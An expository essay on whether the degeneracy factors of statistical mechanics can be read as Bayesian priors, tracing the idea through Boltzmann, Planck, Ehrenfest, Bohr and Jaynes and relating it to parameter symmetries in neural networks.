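# Degeneracy factors as priors: can counting internal configurations tell us what a neural network has learned?

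## What is a degeneracy factor, and what is a prior?

Statistical mechanics derives the large-scale properties of matter, such as the pressure of a gas, from the mechanics of its particles and some assumptions about probability. In this field, the degeneracy factor is the number of distinct microscopic states of a system that have the same energy. In statistics, a prior is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before taking a set of data into account. Physicists called the degeneracy factor an "a priori probability" decades before information theory existed. Researchers now use similar counts to study neural networks, where many different internal settings can produce the same behaviour.

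For an atom in thermal equilibrium, a behaviour is more probable if more internal settings produce it, after accounting for energy. It is much less clear whether this holds for a neural network, whose settings come from training rather than thermal agitation.

### Counting microstates

A microstate is a complete specification of a system. For a classical gas of n molecules, it consists of 6n numbers, three for the position and three for the momentum of each molecule. A macrostate is a coarser description, such as an energy or a pressure, that many microstates share. Every microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, so the pressure of a gas cannot change while all its molecules keep their positions and momenta. But the microstate can change without changing the macrostate, as when two molecules swap positions and momenta, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy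 of Statistical Mechanics* (2023).

For example, two atomic magnets in a magnetic field can each point either along the field or against it. They have four microstates but only three possible energies, because the two arrangements with one magnet pointing each way have the same energy. The middle energy level therefore has a degeneracy factor of 2, and the outer levels have 1 each. With a hundred magnets, only one microstate has all of them pointing along the field, while about 10^29 microstates have half of them pointing each way.

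The probabilities depend on energy as well as on the count. A system that exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T spends less time in a high-energy microstate than in a low-energy one. The time it spends in each is proportional to the Boltzmann factor, exp(-E/kT), where E is the microstate's energy and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts a temperature into an energy. The probability of a single microstate is its Boltzmann factor divided by the partition function, Z, which is the sum of the Boltzmann factors of all the microstates. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

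To get from a microstate to an energy level, add up the microstates in the level. Level i contains g_i of them, where g_i is the degeneracy factor (or "statistical weight"). All have the same energy E_i, so the sum consists of g_i equal terms:

p_i = g_i exp(-E_i/kT) / Z, with Z = Σ_j g_j exp(-E_j/kT)

The derivation assumes that two microstates with the same energy have the same probability, whatever else distinguishes them. Physicists have long argued over what justifies this assumption.

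### A two-level example

Suppose a system has two energy levels. The lower has energy 0 and contains one microstate, and the upper has energy kT and contains three microstates.

| | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0 | kT |
| Degeneracy factor | 1 | 3 |
| Boltzmann factor | 1 | 1/e = 0.368 |
| Product of the two factors | 1 | 3/e = 1.10 |
| Probability of the level | 0.475 | 0.525 |
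| Probability of each microstate in it | 0.475 | 0.175 |

The upper level is more probable than the lower one, even though the lower level's single microstate is more than twice as probable as any microstate in the upper level.

Which level is more probable depends on temperature. For a fixed energy gap E, the upper level is more probable when 3 exp(-E/kT) exceeds 1, which happens when E is smaller than kT ln 3, or about 1.10 kT. As the system cools, the lower level becomes the more probable one, and near absolute zero it has practically all the probability. At high temperatures the Boltzmann factors approach 1, so the energies matter less and the upper level's probability approaches three quarters, its share of the microstates.

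Hydrogen atoms in space come very close to that hot limit. The lowest electronic state of hydrogen is a pair of levels, and the Australian National University's *Class 5 Notes*, from a course on star formation, gives the numbers. In the lower level, the spins of the proton and the electron point in opposite directions, the total spin is 0, and there is one microstate. In the upper level, the spins are parallel, the total spin is 1, and there are three microstates. An atom that drops from the upper to the lower level emits a radio wave 21 centimetres long. The gap between the levels equals kT at only 0.0682 kelvin, and interstellar hydrogen is normally no colder than the cosmic background radiation, which is at 2.72 kelvin. Even at 2.72 kelvin, the Boltzmann factor is about 0.975, so nearly three quarters of the atoms are in the upper level, close to the share that the count of microstates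 alone would give.

Astronomers also use the calculation in reverse, to get a temperature from the populations. *Data Analysis for Precision 21 cm Cosmology* (2019) gives the ratio of upper-level to lower-level atoms as 3 exp(-hν/kT_s), where 3 is the ratio of the two degeneracy factors and hν is the energy gap. T_s, the "spin temperature", is the temperature that makes the equation match the actual populations.

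### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule relates the probability of a hypothesis H before and after someone learns the data D:

P(H|D) = P(H) P(D|H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior. P(D|H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(D), the overall probability of the data, is often called the "evidence", and the result P(H|D) is the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) condenses the rule to "conditional probability = unconditional probability × predictive power" and illustrates it with American mortality figures. Of the people alive in the United States on 1 January 2000, a fraction of 0.00873 died during the year. That is the prior for the hypothesis that a randomly chosen American died. Suppose we then learn that the person was 75 or older. About 57% of those who died were that old, against 6% of the whole population, so the posterior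 is 0.00873 × 0.57 / 0.06, or roughly 0.082, more than nine times the prior.

Updating a prior uses the same arithmetic as the two-level system. Suppose two hypotheses have priors of 1/4 and 3/4, and the data have probability 1 under the first and 1/e under the second. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the data gives 0.250 and 0.276. Dividing each product by their sum gives posteriors of 0.475 and 0.525, the numbers in the table. The second hypothesis predicts the data worse but is still more probable, because its prior was three times as large.

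Term by term, then, the degeneracy factor g_i is in the place of the prior, the Boltzmann factor is in the place of the likelihood, and Z is in the place of the evidence. It does not matter that the g_i are whole numbers and not probabilities. One can divide each of them by the total number of microstates, and the division cancels against Z. Nor does the zero point of energy matter, since adding a constant to every energy multiplies all the Boltzmann factors by a common number, which cancels too. (Likelihoods have the same freedom: only their ratios affect the posterior.)

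Physicists have known about this match for a long time. In *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, LaMont and Wiggins (2017) match the density of states (the degeneracy factor for continuous energies) to the prior, the partition function to the evidence, and the normalised Boltzmann weight to the posterior. They also match the number of observations N to the inverse temperature, 1/kT. With few observations, many parameter values remain plausible, much as a hot system spreads over many states, while a large sample concentrates the posterior near the true value. The earlier *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics* also uses a temperature of 1/N. LaMont and Wiggins acknowledge that theirs is one of at least two proposals for the temperature, so the correspondence is partly a matter of choice.

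In the physical formulas, the probability of a level contains a prior-like factor, g_i, but the probability of a single microstate contains none. Davis (2021), in *The q-canonical ensemble as a consequence of Bayesian superstatistics*, explains that the microstates also have a prior, but it is the same for every microstate and so cancels out of the formula. The prior of a level is the sum of the priors of its microstates. That sum is proportional to g_i only if the microstates have equal priors, so using the count as a prior assumes equal weighting. Suppose instead that the one microstate in the lower level had a prior of 0.7 and the three in the upper level had priors of 0.1 each. The upper level would still contain three microstates, but its probability would fall from 0.525 to about 0.14.

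### How much the likeness proves

So far the resemblance to Bayes' rule is only formal. Any two lists of positive numbers, multiplied together and normalised, have the same form, and the algebra doesn't make either list a prior. In the hydrogen example, exp(-E/kT) describes how contact with warm surroundings affects an atom. It isn't a likelihood, because nobody has collected any data.

The division into two factors is not unique either. *Some observations on the ambivalent role of symmetries in Bayesian inference problems* (2025) treats a Bayesian posterior as a Boltzmann distribution whose energy is the negative logarithm of the prior plus the negative logarithm of the likelihood. The prior has become part of the energy. The same manoeuvre works in physics, because

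g_i exp(-E_i/kT) = exp(-(E_i - kT ln g_i)/kT)

The free energy of level i is E_i - kT ln g_i. In the two-level example, it is 0 for the lower level and kT - 1.10 kT, or about -0.10 kT, for the upper. In this description, the upper level is more probable because its free energy is lower, and there is no separate factor to call a prior. The upper level's probability is 0.525 in both descriptions.

The same expression for entropy appears in physics and in information theory, but the physicist Edwin Jaynes remarked in 1957 that this "does not in itself establish any connection between these fields". Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013), in *Principles of maximum entropy and maximum caliber in statistical physics*, quote the remark and then describe the separate argument Jaynes gave for the connection. Similarly, to justify calling the degeneracy factor a prior, we need a reason to weight microstates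 equally that does not come from the form of the formula.

### Neural networks and a swap of two neurons

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers in it. A simple kind has a single "hidden" layer of units, or neurons, between its input and its output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the input x by a weight w, adds a number b called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the result. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by an outgoing weight a and adds everything up. With d hidden neurons the output is

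f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1 x + b_1) + ... + a_d σ(w_d x + b_d)

A configuration is one full setting of the network's weights and biases. The network's behaviour is the resulting function from inputs to outputs. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) writes the configuration as θ and the function as f_θ. The same distinction applies to larger networks with many layers.

Training adjusts the configuration to fit a set of examples, each an input paired with a desired output. The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs, averaged over the examples. The standard method for reducing it is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from randomly chosen weights. At each of many steps, SGD draws a small random batch of examples, computes how a slight change in each weight would change the loss on that batch, and moves all the weights a small distance in the direction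 that lowers the loss. SGD never counts configurations, so if counts influence what a network learns, they must do it indirectly.

That different configurations can share a behaviour takes only two neurons to show. Let the first have w = 1, b = 0 and a = 2, and the second w = 3, b = -6 and a = -1. With the ReLU as σ, the network computes

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) - ReLU(3x - 6)

For x = 4 this is 8 - 6 = 2. If we exchange the two neurons, the list of six numbers changes from (1, 0, 2, 3, -6, -1) to (3, -6, -1, 1, 0, 2), which is a different point in the space of possible settings. The output for x = 4 is now -6 + 8, which is again 2, and the output is unchanged for every other x too, because the order of the terms does not affect a sum. All three numbers of a neuron have to move together for the function to stay the same. If we exchange only the outgoing weights, the output for x = 1 changes from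 2 to -1.

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, use a swap like this as their first example of a parameter symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general version, that any reordering of a hidden layer's neurons leaves the sum unchanged. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), so ten neurons that all differ give 3,628,800 configurations with the same behaviour.

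This closely resembles the gas, where exchanging two molecules gives a new microstate and the same macrostate. But a network allows such reorderings whatever its behaviour, so they multiply the count for every behaviour by the same factor. That factor cancels when behaviours are compared, just as a constant prior over microstates does. The count favours one behaviour over another only if the number of configurations differs between them.

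## How did the count become an a priori probability before information theory?

In 1877 the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann worked out how energy is distributed in a gas by counting arrangements of molecules. *Translation of Ludwig Boltzmann's Paper* (Sharp and Matschinsky, 2015) is an English version of his paper, which connects the second law of thermodynamics with probability. Boltzmann had to choose a prior, though he did not call it that, and his first choice gave the wrong answer for a real gas.

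### Boltzmann's urn

Boltzmann began by allowing each molecule only the energies 0, ε, 2ε and so on. He regarded this as a fiction that made the arrangements countable. A "complexion" lists the energy of every molecule, so it corresponds to a microstate. A "state distribution" gives only the number of molecules at each energy.

His example has seven molecules that share seven units of energy. The 1,716 complexions fall into 15 state distributions. If one molecule has all seven units, there are seven complexions, because it can be any of the seven. If three molecules have no energy, two have one unit, one has two and one has three, there are 7!/(3! 2!) = 420 complexions. This distribution has the most complexions, and its probability is 420/1,716, or about 0.24.

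Boltzmann used an urn full of paper slips to explain why he counted every complexion equally. The slips are numbered 0 to 7, with equally many of each number. Someone draws seven slips, one per molecule, writes down the numbers, puts the slips back and repeats this many times, then throws out every set that does not add up to seven. The remaining complexions turn up equally often. With a very large number of molecules, the distribution with the most complexions has a number of molecules at each energy that falls exponentially as the energy rises, which is the Boltzmann factor.

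Boltzmann then let the energies vary continuously, and the result came to depend on how the slips in the urn were distributed. If equal intervals of energy get equal numbers of slips, the probability that a molecule has an energy between x and x + dx is proportional to exp(-x/kT) dx. This is correct for discs moving on a plane, but wrong for spheres moving in space. For spheres, each slip must list the three components of velocity, with the same number of slips for every small cell of velocities. The number of cells near energy x grows as √x, so the probability becomes proportional to √x exp(-x/kT) dx. At the same average energy, 9.5% of the molecules have less than a tenth of the average with the first urn, and 4.0% do with the second.

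Boltzmann also had a mechanical reason to prefer velocities. As forces act on the molecules whose positions and velocities lie in some small cell, the cell moves and changes shape, but its volume stays the same (a result now known as Liouville's theorem). A weight proportional to this volume therefore stays correct as the molecules move, while a weight that is uniform in energy does not.

### Planck's weights and Ehrenfest's condition

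Boltzmann's rule of giving equal weight to equal volumes of phase space, the space of a system's positions and momenta, failed for radiation. Under this rule, a vibrating system in equilibrium has an average energy of kT whatever its frequency. A hot cavity can vibrate at infinitely many frequencies, so its total energy would be infinite. Max Planck avoided this by allowing an oscillator of frequency ν only the energies 0, hν, 2hν and so on, where h is Planck's constant, and by weighting these states equally. When hν is 5kT, the average energy is only about 3% of kT.

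Ehrenfest (1914), in *Zum Boltzmannschen Entropie-Wahrscheinlichkeits-Theorem*, wrote that Boltzmann had used a constant weight G over the whole of phase space and that Planck was the first to use a different one. He called G, multiplied by the size of a small region, the "Wahrscheinlichkeit a priori" that a molecule is in that region. He found that the most probable distribution at a given total energy is proportional to G exp(-με), where ε is the molecule's energy and μ behaves like 1/T. This is the degeneracy factor times the Boltzmann factor, so Ehrenfest had named the degeneracy factor a prior probability 34 years before information theory.

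Ehrenfest also asked which weights are permissible. Physicists of the time started from the formula S = k log W, which relates the entropy S of a body to the probability W of its state. If someone slowly compresses a gas without heating it, its entropy stays constant, so log W must too. But Planck's weights depend on the frequencies of the oscillators, which compression changes. A badly chosen weight would therefore make log W change even though no heat had flowed.

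Planck's choice passes this test. If a spring slowly stiffens until its frequency doubles, its energy also doubles, and the ratio E/ν stays the same. An oscillator that had three quanta at the old frequency, with energy 3hν, still has three at the new one, so it stays in a permitted state. Ehrenfest (1917), in *On adiabatic changes of a system in connection with the quantum theory*, generalized this into the hypothesis that slow changes turn permitted motions into permitted motions. Einstein inferred from this, in *Contributions to Quantum Theory*, that the number of possible quantum states does not change during such a process. For systems with one degree of freedom, meaning one coordinate and its momentum, Ehrenfest showed that Boltzmann's relation holds if and only if slow changes preserve the condition that picks out the permitted motions. He left open whether this is also true with more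 degrees of freedom.

### Bohr's equal areas

Niels Bohr used these results in his 1918 paper *On the Quantum Theory of Line-Spectra*, where the "a-priori probability" of a stationary state (one of the permitted motions) is a regular technical term. In the section *Systems of one degree of freedom*, he argued for weighting the states equally.

With one degree of freedom, phase space is a plane, with the position q along one axis and the momentum p along the other. A particle that oscillates traces the same closed curve again and again. Classically, the curve can enclose any area. Quantum theory permits only the curves whose area is a whole number times h:

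∮ p dq = nh

For a harmonic oscillator, the curve is an ellipse of area E/ν, so the condition gives back Planck's energies, E = nhν.

The ring between two successive permitted curves has area (n + 1)h - nh = h, whatever n is and whatever shape the curves have. In classical statistical mechanics, a region's probability is proportional to its area before energy is taken into account, so all the rings are equally probable. If each quantum state also has the same weight, the quantum probabilities match the classical ones, with one state for each ring.

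The two theories still differ when n is small, because neighbouring curves then represent very different motions and it matters a great deal whether the systems are spread over the ring or confined to its edge. The difference becomes negligible at large n, where neighbouring motions are almost the same. Under equal weights, an oscillator at kT = 10hν has an average energy of 9.5hν, compared with the classical value of 10hν, and the relative gap shrinks as the temperature rises. Unequal weights would generally spoil this agreement. With a weight of n + 1 for state n, for example, the average energy of a hot oscillator would approach 2kT, twice the classical value.

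So the classical limit supports equal weights at large n only. For small n, Bohr relied on two other things. One was evidence: Planck's weights gave the right specific heats for solids at low temperatures, where most oscillators are in their lowest states. The other was Ehrenfest's work, from which Bohr concluded that a slow, continuous change does not alter the a priori probability of a state. Any system that such a change can produce from Planck's oscillator must then have equal weights too. (A rotating body was a difficulty, because the change from swinging to rotating passes through a motion that takes infinitely long.)

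### When several states merge into one

When a system has several degrees of freedom, fixing a stationary state normally takes one whole number for each of them, and the resulting states all have equal weights. In *Degenerate Systems*, Bohr considered systems where fewer conditions than degrees of freedom are enough to fix the stationary states, which then no longer have equal weights. His rule for finding a state's weight was to imagine a slightly altered system in which the states are all separate, and to count how many of them merge into that state when the alteration is slowly removed.

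Bohr's example is an electron that moves in a plane around a centre of force. Two whole numbers, n1 and n2, fix the size and shape of the orbit, and n2 measures its angular momentum. Nothing fixes the plane's orientation. A weak magnetic field removes this freedom, because the angular momentum around the field's direction must then be a whole multiple of h/2π. Bohr allowed the multiples from 1 to n2, excluded zero, and counted each one twice because the electron can go round either way. The field splits a single state into 2n2 states, so the a priori probability of the original state is proportional to n2. Later quantum mechanics changed the numbers (an orbital angular momentum with quantum number l has 2l + 1 orientations, including zero), but physicists still find degeneracy factors by counting this way.

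The volume of phase space also gives a weight proportional to n² at large quantum numbers, but volume alone did not determine the weights at small ones. Arnold Sommerfeld had tried to derive weights by assigning a region of phase space to each state, and had proposed several formulas. Bohr objected that the choice of regions was arbitrary, unlike the number of states that separate in a field.

This made weights and counts interchangeable. *Theory of Radiation Equilibrium*, a later paper in Einstein's collected papers, gives every quantum state a weight of 1 and treats a state of higher weight as several distinct states with the same energy.

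### From the most probable distribution to a postulate

Boltzmann had chosen the distribution with the most complexions. In 1922 Charles Galton Darwin and Ralph Fowler instead averaged over all the complexions, using the method of steepest descent, a technique for approximating integrals. In Boltzmann's example of seven molecules, the average numbers of molecules with zero, one, two and three units of energy are 3.23, 1.88, 1.03 and 0.51, whereas the distribution with the most complexions has 3, 2, 1 and 1. The two answers converge as the number of molecules grows, as Boltzmann had already remarked in a footnote.

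Ge and Qian (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Principle, Equal Probability a Priori and Gibbs Paradox*, stress that Darwin and Fowler applied equal weighting to a large isolated system with a fixed total energy, and derived the distribution for a small part of it. Darwin and Fowler did not separately assume that the states of the small part are equally probable before its energy is known.

Richard Tolman's 1938 textbook, *The Principles of Statistical Mechanics*, made equal a priori probabilities an explicit postulate, and most modern textbooks present it the same way. LibreTexts' *The Probabilities of Microstates that Have the Same Energy* concedes that the postulate's logical basis is "not very impressive" but accepts it because the resulting models work. Whether physics can offer a better justification is disputed.

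### Maximum entropy, with and without the count

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 with a paper on communication. The paper measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities with -Σ p ln p, the same expression that physics uses for entropy. In 1957 Jaynes proposed to derive statistical mechanics from this measure. Jaynes argued that someone who knows only a system's average energy should adopt the probabilities with the highest entropy among those that give this average. Any other choice would amount to claiming information that they do not have.

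The degeneracy factor comes in when we go from microstates to levels. Let level i have total probability p_i and contain g_i microstates. The microstates in a level have the same energy, so the constraint on the average cannot tell them apart, and the entropy is highest if they share p_i equally. Each then has probability p_i/g_i, and the entropy is

S = -Σ g_i (p_i/g_i) ln(p_i/g_i) = -Σ p_i ln(p_i/g_i)

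We want the largest S for which the p_i add up to one and Σ p_i E_i has a given value. Introduce a multiplier for each constraint, α and β, and set the derivative with respect to each p_i to zero:

-ln(p_i/g_i) - 1 - α - βE_i = 0

p_i = g_i exp(-1 - α) exp(-βE_i)

The probabilities must sum to one, so exp(-1 - α) equals 1/Z. The average energy determines β, which equals 1/kT. This gives p_i = g_i exp(-E_i/kT)/Z, as before. Under these constraints, this distribution minimizes Σ p_i ln(p_i/g_i), which is called the relative entropy of the p_i with respect to the g_i. Strictly, the relative entropy is defined with respect to the g_i divided by their sum, which only adds a constant.

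If we leave out the g_i and maximise -Σ p_i ln p_i over the levels, the same steps give p_i proportional to exp(-βE_i), as if every level contained one microstate. In the earlier example of two magnets, let each magnet that points against the field add ε to the total energy, and let the total energy average ε/2.

| Magnets pointing against the field | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degeneracy factor | 1 | 2 | 1 |
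| Probability with g_i | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0.063 |
| Probability without g_i | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 |

We can check this without using entropy. Each magnet has an average energy of ε/4, so it points against the field a quarter of the time. If the magnets do not affect each other, both point against the field with probability 1/16, or about 0.063. The calculation without g_i gives nearly twice that, as though the magnets tended to line up.

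In a system with only two levels, leaving out the degeneracy factors would not change the probabilities, because the average energy alone determines them. It would make the temperature wrong instead. In the earlier two-level example, where the upper level has a probability of 0.525, the temperature would come out negative.

### Can entropy supply its own prior?

Ge and Qian argue that maximising entropy cannot determine the g_i. They start from a theorem about drawing many independent samples from a prior distribution and keeping only the sets of samples in which some quantity, such as energy, has a specified average. Within those sets, the distribution of a single sample approaches the prior multiplied by an exponential factor. Of all distributions with that average, this one has the smallest relative entropy with respect to the prior. In Boltzmann's urn, for example, the mixture of slips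 is the prior, and throwing out the sets with the wrong total produces the exponential factor. The theorem holds for any mixture, so it cannot determine which one is right. In Ge and Qian's account, Jaynes's original rule is the special case of a uniform prior.

To show that a uniform prior can fail, they consider the number of particles in a small open region of a large container. Suppose that we know only the average number, m. Maximising -Σ p_n ln p_n over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives a geometric distribution, in which each number is less probable than the one before by a constant ratio. But experiments that count fluorescent molecules in a tiny volume find a Poisson distribution when the particles are nearly independent:

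p_n = m^n exp(-m)/n!

When the average number of particles is 10, the geometric distribution gives zero a probability of 1/11, higher than for any other number, while the Poisson distribution gives it a probability of about 0.00005.

Equal weighting in phase space gives the Poisson result. If the container consists of N regions of equal size, each particle has a probability of 1/N of being in a given region. With mN independent particles, the number in that region follows a binomial distribution, which approaches the Poisson distribution as N grows. The Poisson formula contains 1/n! because the n! orders in which n particles can be listed all describe the same group. In terms of relative entropy, the right prior for n is proportional to 1/n!, and substituting it for g_i gives the Poisson formula exactly. Ge and Qian conclude that the prior has to come from mechanics, specifically from uniformity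 in phase space and the conservation of quantities such as energy.

The example rules out treating every particle number as equally probable in advance. It is less damaging to Jaynes, who did not propose applying the rule to whatever variable was convenient. In 1957 he divided statistical mechanics into a physical part, which is listing a system's states correctly, and a statistical part, which is inference. Maximising entropy over the microstates of the open region also gives the Poisson distribution. However, Jaynes's defenders cannot claim that maximising entropy produced the list of microstates.

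Jaynes made the extra ingredient explicit in his work of the 1960s. For a continuous variable x, he replaced -∫ p ln p dx, whose maximum depends on the choice of variable, with

S = -∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)) dx

where m(x) is a measure, the continuous counterpart of g_i. For Boltzmann's spheres, m is constant if x stands for the three components of velocity and proportional to √x if x is the energy, and both versions give the same gas. Jaynes accepted that maximising S does not determine m. Finding it takes a separate argument, for which he turned to the symmetries of the problem.

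## Why does equal weighting of microstates work in physics?

Statistical mechanics gives equal weight to equal volumes of phase space. Physicists agree on how to calculate with this rule, but Myrvold (2014), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, finds little agreement on why it works. Each of the four common arguments leaves something unproved. They are based on the conservation of phase-space volume, the time a system spends in each region, the fact that the huge majority of states look like equilibrium, and the lack of any reason to prefer one state.

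### Liouville's theorem

Let H(q, p) be the energy of a system with position q and momentum p. The laws of motion are

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = -∂H/∂q

Now imagine a small patch of phase space and let every point in it move according to these laws. The patch's area grows at a relative rate of

∂/∂q (∂H/∂p) + ∂/∂p (-∂H/∂q) = 0

The two terms cancel, so the area stays constant. With more coordinates, each pair of position and momentum cancels in the same way. For example, free particles of mass 1 with positions between 0 and 1 and momenta between 1 and 2 fill a square of area 1. One unit of time later, the faster particles have moved further, and the square has become a parallelogram, also of area 1.

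A uniform distribution over phase space therefore stays uniform. This matters because a system in equilibrium has steady large-scale properties, so the probabilities that describe it should be steady too.

But Liouville's theorem only allows equal weighting and does not require it, because any distribution whose density depends only on conserved quantities is also steady. For example, if two oscillators have a fixed total energy and do not interact, each keeps its own energy forever. We could give double weight to every state in which the first oscillator has more than half of the total, and the weighting would stay constant because no state ever enters or leaves that group.

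### Ergodicity

The lopsided weights depend on a barrier that no trajectory crosses. A system is ergodic if it has no such barrier, meaning that we cannot divide its states of a given energy into two parts of nonzero volume that trajectories never leave. In 1931 George Birkhoff proved that, for almost all starting states, an ergodic system in the long run spends a share of its time in each region equal to that region's share of the volume. For an ergodic system, equal weighting is the only steady distribution that gives zero probability to every set of zero volume.

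"Almost all" also means all except a set of zero volume, and such a set can still be large in other ways. For instance, the fractions have zero length on the number line, although every interval contains infinitely many of them. Someone who uses Birkhoff's theorem is therefore already assuming that sets of zero volume are negligible.

Showing that real systems are ergodic is harder. According to *Khinchin's ergodicity and typicality in statistical mechanics* (2026), Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest, who gave the hypothesis its classic formulation, doubted that any ergodic systems existed. We now know that some do. In 1963 Yakov Sinai conjectured that hard balls are ergodic in a box where a ball that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one. *Further Developments of Sinai's Ideas* (2015) credits Sinai with a proof for two balls, and *Unconditional Proof of the Boltzmann-Sinai Ergodic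 Hypothesis* (Simányi, 2008) proves it for any number.

Other systems are certainly not ergodic. In an ideal gas the molecules never collide, so each keeps its own energy, and in a solid the atoms only vibrate around fixed positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that statistical mechanics works well for both, so ergodicity can't be the general reason for its success.

Adding a weak interaction does not always make a system spread its energy evenly. In 1955 Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou reported a computer simulation of up to 64 masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. They put all the energy into one pattern of vibration and expected it to spread evenly over all the patterns. Instead, after a long time, nearly all of it returned to the first. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues, 2024) connects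 this result with a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov, Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser. The theorem implies that, for a broad class of systems with completely regular motion, a small enough disturbance leaves most trajectories regular and only slightly deformed.

Even an ergodic system may take far too long to visit all its microstates. If we halve the range of each position and momentum coordinate of a gas with only 100 molecules, we get 2^600 cells, or about 4 × 10^180. A gas that entered a new cell 10^24 times a second would need some 10^156 seconds to visit them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Boltzmann similarly estimated that it would take about 10^(10^14) seconds for the concentration of a sphere of air with a radius of one centimetre to differ from the average by 1%.

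We can watch a gas approach equilibrium, so our instruments can't simply be recording the long-run average, which does not change. This contradicts the common textbook answer that an instrument records something close to that average because a measurement takes a long time by molecular standards.

The mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin avoided part of this problem by considering only quantities that are sums over the molecules, such as the total kinetic energy. With very many molecules, the time average of such a quantity is close to its volume average for most starting states, even if the system is not ergodic. The gas does not have to visit every cell, because nearly all the cells give almost the same value. Khinchin's proof covers too narrow a class of quantities for realistic systems, but the idea behind it leads to another defence of equal weighting.

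### Typicality

If a box holds 10,000 gas molecules, between 49% and 51% of them are in the left half in about 95% of the available phase-space volume. With a million molecules, less than one part in 10^88 of the volume lies outside this range. States in this overwhelming majority are called typical. Supporters of typicality argue that we should expect a gas to look like equilibrium because almost all of its possible states do.

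This argument depends on how we measure the majority. Suppose we give each molecule, independently, a probability of 3/4 of being on the left. With a million molecules, practically all of the probability is then on states with about 75% of them on the left, and evenly spread states are very unlikely.

*Reviving Frequentism* (2021) replies that the exact measure is unimportant, because every measure that is "absolutely continuous" with respect to volume picks out the same behaviour as typical. A measure has this property if it gives zero probability to every set of zero volume. The lopsided measure also has this property, yet it reverses which behaviour counts as typical. The reply works if the exceptional states have exactly zero volume, but in a gas with finitely many molecules they have a tiny but nonzero volume, and another measure can give them most of the probability.

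A better objection to the lopsided measure is that it does not last, because the surplus on the left disappears as the molecules move about. Phase-space volume stays constant as the system evolves, by Liouville's theorem. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) concludes that this constancy is the only defensible reason for judging typicality by phase-space volume. But the theorem does not single out one measure, so neither does this justification. *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) cites only one earlier attempt to justify the choice, by Itamar Pitowsky, and criticises it.

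*Grand-Canonical Typicality* (2026) denies that equal weighting involves any guess about probabilities. It defines a system as being in thermal equilibrium when it behaves like the overwhelming majority of states with the same energy. The definition is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the gas in a particular bottle is in equilibrium. A system's dynamics might keep it away from the majority. For example, two oscillators that never interact won't share their energy, even if they share it in most of the possible states. The physicist Sheldon Goldstein answers that a large system's dynamics would have to be "ridiculously special" to keep it out of equilibrium. His answer is plausible for a gas, but it is not a proof.

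Myrvold makes a more modest claim, which is easier to defend. Suppose a partition confines a gas of N molecules to half of a box, and someone removes it. The possible states then fill only 1/2^N of the available phase-space volume. They spread through the whole available region in ever finer threads, but by Liouville's theorem their total volume stays the same. Someone who knows this history has no grounds for treating all the available states as equally probable, yet equal weighting predicts the pressure correctly. Myrvold argues that this is because no feasible measurement can distinguish the threads from a uniform spread. A wide range of initial probabilities leads to the same predictions, and equal weighting is a convenient stand-in for all of them. Some initial probabilities still have to be ruled out as unreasonable, so the dynamics explain most of the success of equal weighting, but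 not all of it.

### Indifference

The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to prefer any of them. For a continuous quantity, the resulting probabilities depend on how we describe it, which weakens what seems to be the simplest defence of equal weighting. In Boltzmann's example of two urns, assigning equal probabilities to equal ranges of velocity gives different probabilities for a molecule's energy than assigning them to equal ranges of energy.

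Indifference also fails for the past. Suppose we open a flask and find half-melted ice in lukewarm water. Most microstates compatible with what we see lead to more melting, which is what happens. But the laws of motion work equally well in reverse, so most of these microstates also came from a past with less ice. If we treated them all as equally probable, we would conclude that the ice had formed by itself out of lukewarm water.

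Tolman avoided both mistakes. He applied his postulate to positions and momenta because Liouville's theorem gives uniformity in those variables a physical meaning. He also held that only agreement with experiment could ultimately justify the postulate.

### What quantum mechanics adds

Quantum mechanics makes the count literal for a system in a confined space. A particle between two walls a distance L apart behaves as a wave, and a whole number n of half-wavelengths must fit between the walls. Its momentum is then nh/2L, and for a particle of mass m the energy is

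E_n = n² ε, with ε = h²/8mL²

Only finitely many values of n give an energy below any chosen limit. In a cubic box, each state has three whole numbers, one for each direction, and its energy is (n_x² + n_y² + n_z²) ε. The lowest level, 3ε, contains one state. The next levels, 6ε, 9ε, 11ε, 12ε and 14ε, contain 3, 3, 3, 1 and 6 states. So the particle has 17 states with energies up to 14ε, ignoring spin.

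At high energies this agrees with the older rule of one state for each cell of phase space, where a cell has volume h³ in three dimensions. Up to an energy of 10,000ε, there are about 512,000 states and about 524,000 cells. The gap of about 2% shrinks as the energy rises.

A quantum system can also be in any of infinitely many combinations of these states, but the number of independent states, those that a measurement could tell apart with certainty, is finite. Every complete set of independent states in a level contains the same number of them, so the count does not depend on a choice of coordinates. Baldovin and colleagues draw a parallel between a classical macrostate, which is a region of phase space, and a quantum macrostate, which is a subspace of the possible quantum states. A subspace has a dimension, which is a whole number, instead of a volume.

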